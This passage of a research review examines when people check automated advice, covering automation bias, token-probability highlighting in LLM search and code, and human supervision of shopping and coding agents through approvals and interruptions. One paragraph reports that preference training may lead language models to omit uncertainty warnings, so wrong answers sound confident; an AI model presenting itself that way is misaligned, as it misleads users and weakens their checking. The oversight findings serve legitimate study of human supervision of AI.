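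Fast learning makes estimates less accurate when the aid's reliability is stable. If the aid is always 80% reliable, the fast learner's estimate is typically about 9 percentage points too high or too low, compared with 4 for the slow learner. The fast learner will therefore start and stop checking in response to chance runs of correct or incorrect advice. Both people may be trying to follow expected value, but neither will check only and always when checking is worthwhile.

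First impressions of an aid may also last too long. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* gave people immediate feedback while an aid's reliability changed from block to block. Their trust depended on the aid's initial reliability but did not follow the later changes. Their performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but that could be because they kept following its advice. Trust is also only a rough indicator of how closely people check.

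People may also learn from the consequences of skipping a check. When an aid is usually right, skipping saves effort and rarely leads to trouble, so each skipped check makes skipping the next one more tempting. Manzey and colleagues compare this to what other researchers call "learned carelessness". Students in their second experiment kept up the necessary checks for the full two hours, but Manzey and colleagues point out that such carelessness usually takes months or years to develop in real work.

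### Automation bias as a shortcut

The best-known rival account is automation bias, the shortcut that Spain and Bliss suspected in their radar task. Mosier and Skitka (1996), whom *Adaptable Automation Transparency* quotes, defined it as using an aid's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Expected-value theories also predict that people will look for less information when they have an aid, but because the information is worth less to them. People relying on a shortcut could fail to look even when the information is worth having.

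Some evidence comes from comparing the same information with and without advice. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students the vehicle task with no, medium or high levels of added information about how the system had scored the vehicles. Each student completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without one. Students who had the added information also judged whether that information was accurate on each mission.

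Students with recommendations chose vehicles faster and more accurately, but they were worse at telling accurate information from inaccurate. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people without a recommendation examined the information more closely because they expected more from it. The arithmetic supports this. Someone choosing between two equally likely plans has a 50% chance of being wrong, while someone with an aid that is right 80% of the time can reduce that to 20% by following it. If a mistake means losing 10 units, a perfect check is worth 5 units to the first person and 2 to the second.

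But a shortcut would have the same effect, and closer scrutiny did not lead to better choices. The added information significantly improved vehicle selection only when students also had recommendations. A better test would be to tell people truthfully that a coin toss had decided each recommendation. Expected-value theories predict that they would then examine the information as closely as if they had no recommendation. Examining it less closely would be evidence of a shortcut.

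Automation bias also includes giving too little weight to information a person already has. Manzey and colleagues describe a simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots whose aid was wrong did worse than pilots without an aid, mainly because they followed its advice even though the movement they could feel contradicted it. The problem was greater with an aid that recommended actions than with one that only reported where the ice was. The pilots did not have to open a display to feel the aircraft move, so the effort of getting information is a poor explanation. They may still have believed that the aid was more likely to be right than their own sense of what was happening.

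The idea of a fixed shortcut is also hard to reconcile with some findings. In the life-support simulation, students checked more closely after seeing the aid make a mistake, but only on the function that had failed. In the experiment by Loft and colleagues, people also checked more when the stakes were higher. A supporter of the automation-bias account could reply that people use the shortcut less when they are worried, but that makes the account much harder to distinguish from expected value.

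### Advice that acts on the decision itself

Accumulator models offer a different explanation, in which advice changes how people decide rather than where they look. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* describes a model of this kind that Luke Strickland and colleagues developed for automated decision aids, such as one that tells air traffic controllers whether two aircraft may come too close together.

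In a simple version, each possible answer has a running total of evidence, and the person gives the answer whose total reaches a threshold first. Suppose the threshold is 10 units and the aid wrongly recommends Plan A. The person sees everything on the display, and evidence builds up at an average of 1 unit a second for Plan A and 1.2 for Plan B. The table shows two ways the recommendation could change the result.

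| Effect of the advice | Plan A reaches the threshold | Plan B reaches the threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 s | 8.3 s | B, correctly |
| Slows evidence for B by 0.3 a second | 10.0 s | 11.1 s | A, wrongly |
| Speeds up evidence for A by 0.3 a second | 7.7 s | 8.3 s | A, wrongly |

In the last two rows, the person accepts wrong advice after looking at the same information as someone who would have rejected it. Decision times can help distinguish the two processes, because the wrong choice takes longer than an unaided decision in one case and less time in the other. According to Gegoff and colleagues, the modelling showed that people inhibit decisions that disagree with a recommendation, as in the second row.

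Unlike expected-value theories, an accumulator model predicts how advice will affect people who have already seen all the evidence. It could also explain the results for confidence labels in the vehicle task. If low-confidence advice suppresses disagreement less than high-confidence advice does, people will reject low-confidence advice more often, whether it is right or wrong, without looking any harder. Tatasciore and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 2024.

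However, this kind of model does not by itself explain why people look at reliable automation half as often as unreliable automation, or why they open more readings after an aid has failed. The two theories are compatible, since the value of information could determine what a person looks at and the advice could influence what they do with it. They offer competing explanations only when a researcher tries to infer people's checking from their decisions.

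### How much effort can explain

Researchers can make almost any result fit an expected-value theory by choosing how heavily effort counts against checking. They can explain a failure to check by assuming that the effort outweighed the expected benefit, and explain checking by assuming the reverse. The theory is testable only if there is some limit on how much the weight given to effort can vary.

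Some students asked for the Recommender's reasoning on only some missions. Suppose that seeing it reduces the chance of a mistake by 1 percentage point for every point of rated difficulty, and that a mistake on a low-risk mission costs 20 cents. On a low-risk mission rated 5, the reasoning then saves 1 cent on average. A student who asks for it on low-risk missions only when they are rated 5 or more must therefore value the effort at about 1 cent.

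If a mistake on a high-risk mission costs 40 cents, the same student should ask whenever the rating is above 2.5. The average rating on missions where students did not ask was 3.86, so they should have asked much more often, but requests rose only from 37% to 40%. For effort alone to explain this, asking would have to take nearly twice as much effort on high-risk missions, but the click and the display were the same.

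More plausibly, students saw little difference between the stakes, or wanted the graphs only to save themselves work. Researchers can test the first explanation by asking students how much they think each kind of mistake costs, and the second by seeing whether students still ask for the graphs when accuracy no longer affects their pay.

Charging people to check, as Loft and colleagues did, gives researchers a cost they can control. If they doubled both the charge for the calculator and the loss from a mistake, people who cared only about money should check as often as before. If mental effort also matters, people should check somewhat more, because the effort would not double. Researchers could estimate the effort from the size of the increase and use that estimate to predict how often the same people would check at other prices.

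## Confidence cues and the checking of AI-generated answers, code and actions

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People now use these models to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks such as shopping. In the vehicle task, operators had everything they needed for a check on the screen, whereas checking a language model's output usually means finding evidence by searching again, opening a source or running the code. This takes more effort, but it also leaves a record, so researchers can see who checked and when.

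### Red numbers in a search answer

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people to choose the better of two cars for a delivery business, meaning the one with more cargo space for its length. People could ask a search tool built on a language model up to ten questions, and could ask again if they doubted an answer.

In the first of two experiments, 51 people used the tool, which tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car in the last of five tasks. The 27 people who received a wrong answer all chose the wrong car. None of them asked about the measurement again, although it was oddly small for a large car. A second group used an ordinary search engine, and 93% of them chose correctly on that task. The group took about twice as long per task (3.4 minutes compared with 1.6).

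The second experiment added a confidence cue. The tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. One group saw only the red highlights, another also saw green highlights on the more probable measurements, and a control group saw no colours. In the last of three tasks, the tool's first answer was often wrong, and both groups with highlights saw the doubtful figure in red. In that task, 26% of the control group chose the right car, compared with 53% of people who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours.

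Those percentages alone don't show that anyone checked. There were only two cars, so a person shown red could have picked the other one without checking, as Max did with low-confidence advice. The log of questions is better evidence of checking. The table shows how many people whose first question asked for the whole comparison then asked a meaningful follow-up question.

| | Second task (right answer) | Third task (wrong answer) |
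|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Highlighting | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

Without highlighting, people were no more likely to ask again when the answer was wrong than when it was right. With highlighting, 48% asked again after a wrong answer and 21% after a right one, which fits the prediction of expected-value theories that people check more where an error is more likely. About half still didn't ask again after a wrong answer. On the third task, highlighting raised the share of people who asked again by 38 percentage points and the share who chose correctly by about 30 points, so the extra questions could account for the improvement.

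Spatharioti and colleagues tested the cue under favorable conditions. They gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first in the third task. The red cue therefore coincided with the mistake, and people who asked again got the right figures. Outside the laboratory, a model may repeat its mistake, so asking it again is a weaker check than looking the car up elsewhere.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether high confidence reduces checking. People without highlighting asked again only about one time in ten, so green highlights could not have lowered the rate much.

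### Why an improbable word may not be a mistake

The red and green highlights came from token probabilities. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and at each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability. That probability measures how likely the model was to continue the text with that token, not how likely the text is to be right.

Suppose a model is naming a variable in a program. It gives "total" a probability of 30%, "result" and "sum" 25% each, and "count" 20%. Whichever name it writes will have a low probability, but the program works equally well with all four. If the same model has learned a wrong date from its training text, it may give that date a probability of 95%. A person who checked the least probable tokens first would inspect the variable name and skip the date.

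Token probability is an unreliable guide to how likely the text is to be wrong, and it doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be or whether a check would reveal it.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers at a technology company. The programmers had up to ten minutes for each of three tasks, and started each one from a flawed solution by Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. One task had no highlights, one highlighted the tokens to which Codex had assigned the lowest probabilities, and one highlighted the tokens that a programmer was likely to change. To identify the tokens likely to be changed, the researchers had given the same flawed solutions to other programmers, six for each task, and marked whatever at least four of them changed.

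| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Highlighting improbable tokens did not help programmers on any measure. They finished significantly faster when the highlights marked likely edits instead, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the benefit of highlighting likely edits, since 44% of programmers ran out of time with those highlights, compared with 70% in each of the other two conditions.

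Highlights had little effect on what programmers edited unless the highlighted code needed changing. Programmers changed 65% of the tokens highlighted as likely edits, while programmers who saw no highlights changed 47% of the same tokens. For improbable tokens, programmers changed 26% with highlights and 23% without.

Highlights could also lead people to neglect whatever is unmarked, though they don't seem to have done so in this experiment. The averages imply that programmers changed roughly 13% of the remaining tokens whether or not they saw the likely edits highlighted. In one task, deleting a single highlighted zero was enough to pass the tests but left the program wrong in one special case. Three of the nine programmers who saw that highlight made this mistake, as did three of the ten who saw improbable tokens highlighted and two of the eleven who saw no highlights. These numbers are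 too small to show whether the highlight contributed to the mistake.

Edits measure the errors programmers caught more than how closely they checked, because a programmer can inspect a token and leave it unchanged. The better highlights also came close to an answer key, since they were based on how other people had already repaired the same code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a general version on records of programmers' edits, but that version would make its own mistakes.

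The solutions show how highlights based on token probability missed errors. In one, the task required Python, but Codex closed parts of the program with the word "end", which is an error in that language. It had begun the function in the style of another language, where "end" normally follows, so the word was probable and was not highlighted. In another, the highlights fell on ordinary words such as "if" and "return" and missed a stray zero that made every result wrong. One programmer saw so many highlights that they became "noise", and ignored them all. Expected-value theories predict that people will disregard a cue that doesn't help them find errors.

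Token probability was probably a better guide in the car experiment because the tool highlighted only measurements. A car has one correct figure for its cargo space, so probability split among several figures suggests uncertainty about the answer, whereas a split among variable names may only mean that several would be right. Even for facts, Spatharioti and colleagues warn that token probabilities do not necessarily match the chance of being correct, and that the mismatch can grow when developers adjust a model to suit human preferences.

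### Doubt in words, and links that people leave unopened

A model's answer can also include a statement of uncertainty, but Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that publicly available models seldom included one, even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers asked for a statement of confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. With the earlier figures, where a mistake loses 10 units and a perfect check uses 2, checking such an answer would prevent an average loss of 4.7 units. A reader who took "confident" to mean 90% likely to be right would expect the check to prevent a loss of only 1 unit, and so would not check.

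Zhou and colleagues also found that people relied heavily on the models' answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. In the data developers use to adjust models to human preferences, people tended to mark down texts that expressed uncertainty. Training on such ratings may therefore teach models to leave out the warnings that would prompt people to check an answer.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested the effects of expressing uncertainty in words in an experiment with 404 people. According to the summary by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) in *When Should I Trust This?*, the wording affected how much people relied on the answers and trusted the system, and small differences in phrasing mattered a great deal. Warren and colleagues also cite the experiment as evidence that people often don't open the links that come with an answer. The experiment is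 therefore stronger evidence that expressing doubt changes how much people agree with an answer than that it leads them to check the sources.

Opening the sources seems to help. In a later experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Warren and colleagues also describe, people who checked the sources were better at telling when they could rely on an answer, although they still accepted some wrong ones. Including sources also made people more confident in their own responses and appeared to make the answers more credible. A list of links can therefore increase agreement even among people who never click them.

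Research that Warren and colleagues cite found that people engaged more with evidence when it was built into the page, for example behind a dropdown button. SEEV would predict this, because the evidence is just as useful but takes less effort to reach.

Highlighting can also change how often people agree with a model. In another experiment that Warren and colleagues mention, highlighting uncertain parts of a model's output made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. A shift in bias would produce this pattern. In the car experiment, by contrast, people mostly responded to red by asking again.

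### What people say about their own checking

Some people describe their own checking much as the theory does. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users of AI chatbots, and one said that a confidence indicator could show "how much research I should put in myself". Another thought that high confidence meant the system had already verified its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

In the same researchers' survey of 1,000 users in the United States, most said they verified answers at least some of the time. They said they mainly looked for outside information and inspected sources, and relied less on the system's stated confidence. These are recollections, and people may remember the times they checked better than the times they didn't.

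Interviewees also disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took 85% as the probability that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

Two people who both follow expected value could respond to the same 85% label in opposite ways if they interpret it differently. Suppose an answer contains ten statements. If 85% is the probability that the whole answer is correct, there is a 15% chance that it contains a mistake. If 85% is the share of statements that are accurate, the answer contains one or two mistakes, and a reader who needs every statement to be right should always check.

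Warren and colleagues compared labels, percentages, sources and other indicators in an experiment with 5,151 people. The indicators slightly changed how people perceived the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured perceptions such as trust and accuracy, so it can't show whether any indicator led people to check the answer.

### Watching an assistant that acts

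An AI agent carries out tasks as well as giving advice, so a person may have to check actions it has already taken. *When Interfaces “Act for You” (2026)* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 72 people did three short shopping tasks with an assistant on a mock website. In some tasks, the assistant only recommended products and settings. In others, it added items to the cart, applied coupons and chose the shipping, and people could undo or change what it had done. For about half of the participants, the assistant also previewed each action and gave a short reason for it.

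People finished about 26 seconds sooner when the assistant acted for them than when it only recommended a choice. Their odds of overriding at least one of its choices were also three times as high. Some of that increase may come from the way the tasks worked, because a person who disliked a recommendation could choose something else and had less to undo.

The preview and reason increased the share of looking time people spent on the assistant's messages by about 5 percentage points when the assistant only made recommendations, and by more when it acted. After an action, people given these explanations also looked at the cart or controls about a third of a second sooner.

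With the explanations, people did not look back and forth between messages and controls more often, though the researchers had expected them to. The reported model implies that, when the assistant acted, people switched between the two about 30% less often than without the explanations. The researchers interpret this as more efficient checking, but it could equally mean that people read the assistant's account of what it had done and compared it with the cart less often.

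Planted mistakes in the cart would have helped to separate these interpretations, but the experiment had none. An override might have corrected an error or just expressed a preference for another product. The assistant's explanations changed where people looked but had no detectable effect on how often they overrode it, so there was no sign that people caught more errors or agreed with it more. The assistant never stated how confident it was, so the experiment tested only transparency.

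People said they trusted the assistant more when they saw the explanations, especially if it acted for them. The questionnaire results warrant some caution, because the paper reports an average perceived transparency score of 5.18 on a scale that ends at 5.

### Approving and interrupting coding agents

The best field data on supervising AI agents come from programmers. A coding agent can edit files, run commands and test its work over many steps. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can approve each action in advance or let the agent proceed and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

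Anthropic studied how people's oversight of an AI agent changes with experience. According to the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also used automatic approval more often. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

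It can make sense to read some actions before approving them and to approve others unread. Suppose one action in 100 is wrong, and reading an action takes 10 seconds. If a bad edit takes 5 minutes to undo, approving an action unread loses 3 seconds on average, which is less than the time spent reading it. If the action could delete data that took ten hours to produce, approving it unread loses 6 minutes on average, so it is worth reading every time.

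However, the figures don't show whether experienced users interrupted at the right moments, because they don't include whether the agent was making a mistake. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would give them more reason to interrupt. And people who find an agent unhelpful may stop using it, which would leave fewer of them among users with hundreds of sessions.

*SWE-chat (2026)* studied logs of real programming sessions and measured security flaws in the resulting code. Claude Code users interrupted the agent in between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it was writing. They objected to its work after about 46% of their prompts, and this rate differed little between sessions where they shared the programming and "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote all the code.

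The rates of security flaws differed much more. Vibe coding introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the work and 0.12 when people worked alone. If objections were a good measure of checking, users would seem to have checked no more often when vibe coding, even though flaws were about three times as common as in shared work.

Objections are only a rough measure of how closely people check, though. A user can object to a broken button without reading any code, while a program with a security flaw may appear to work perfectly. People may also choose vibe coding for projects in which a flaw would do little harm, in which case expected value would not require closer checking. The logs do show that frequent objections don't guarantee that people are finding the most serious errors.

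Developers' own accounts suggest that they approve some code with little understanding of it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval (2026)*, developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents and deal with interruptions agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. This is a correlation between questionnaire answers. The effort of monitoring may lead people to approve code unread, or code they don't understand may make monitoring harder.

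The same developers described what would persuade them to give an agent more freedom. About 66% of the answers concerned reliability, and 59% concerned limits on what agents can do, actions that people can observe, or changes that people can reverse. Limits and reversible changes reduce the harm a mistake can do, so fewer actions are worth checking, while actions that are easier to observe take less effort to check.
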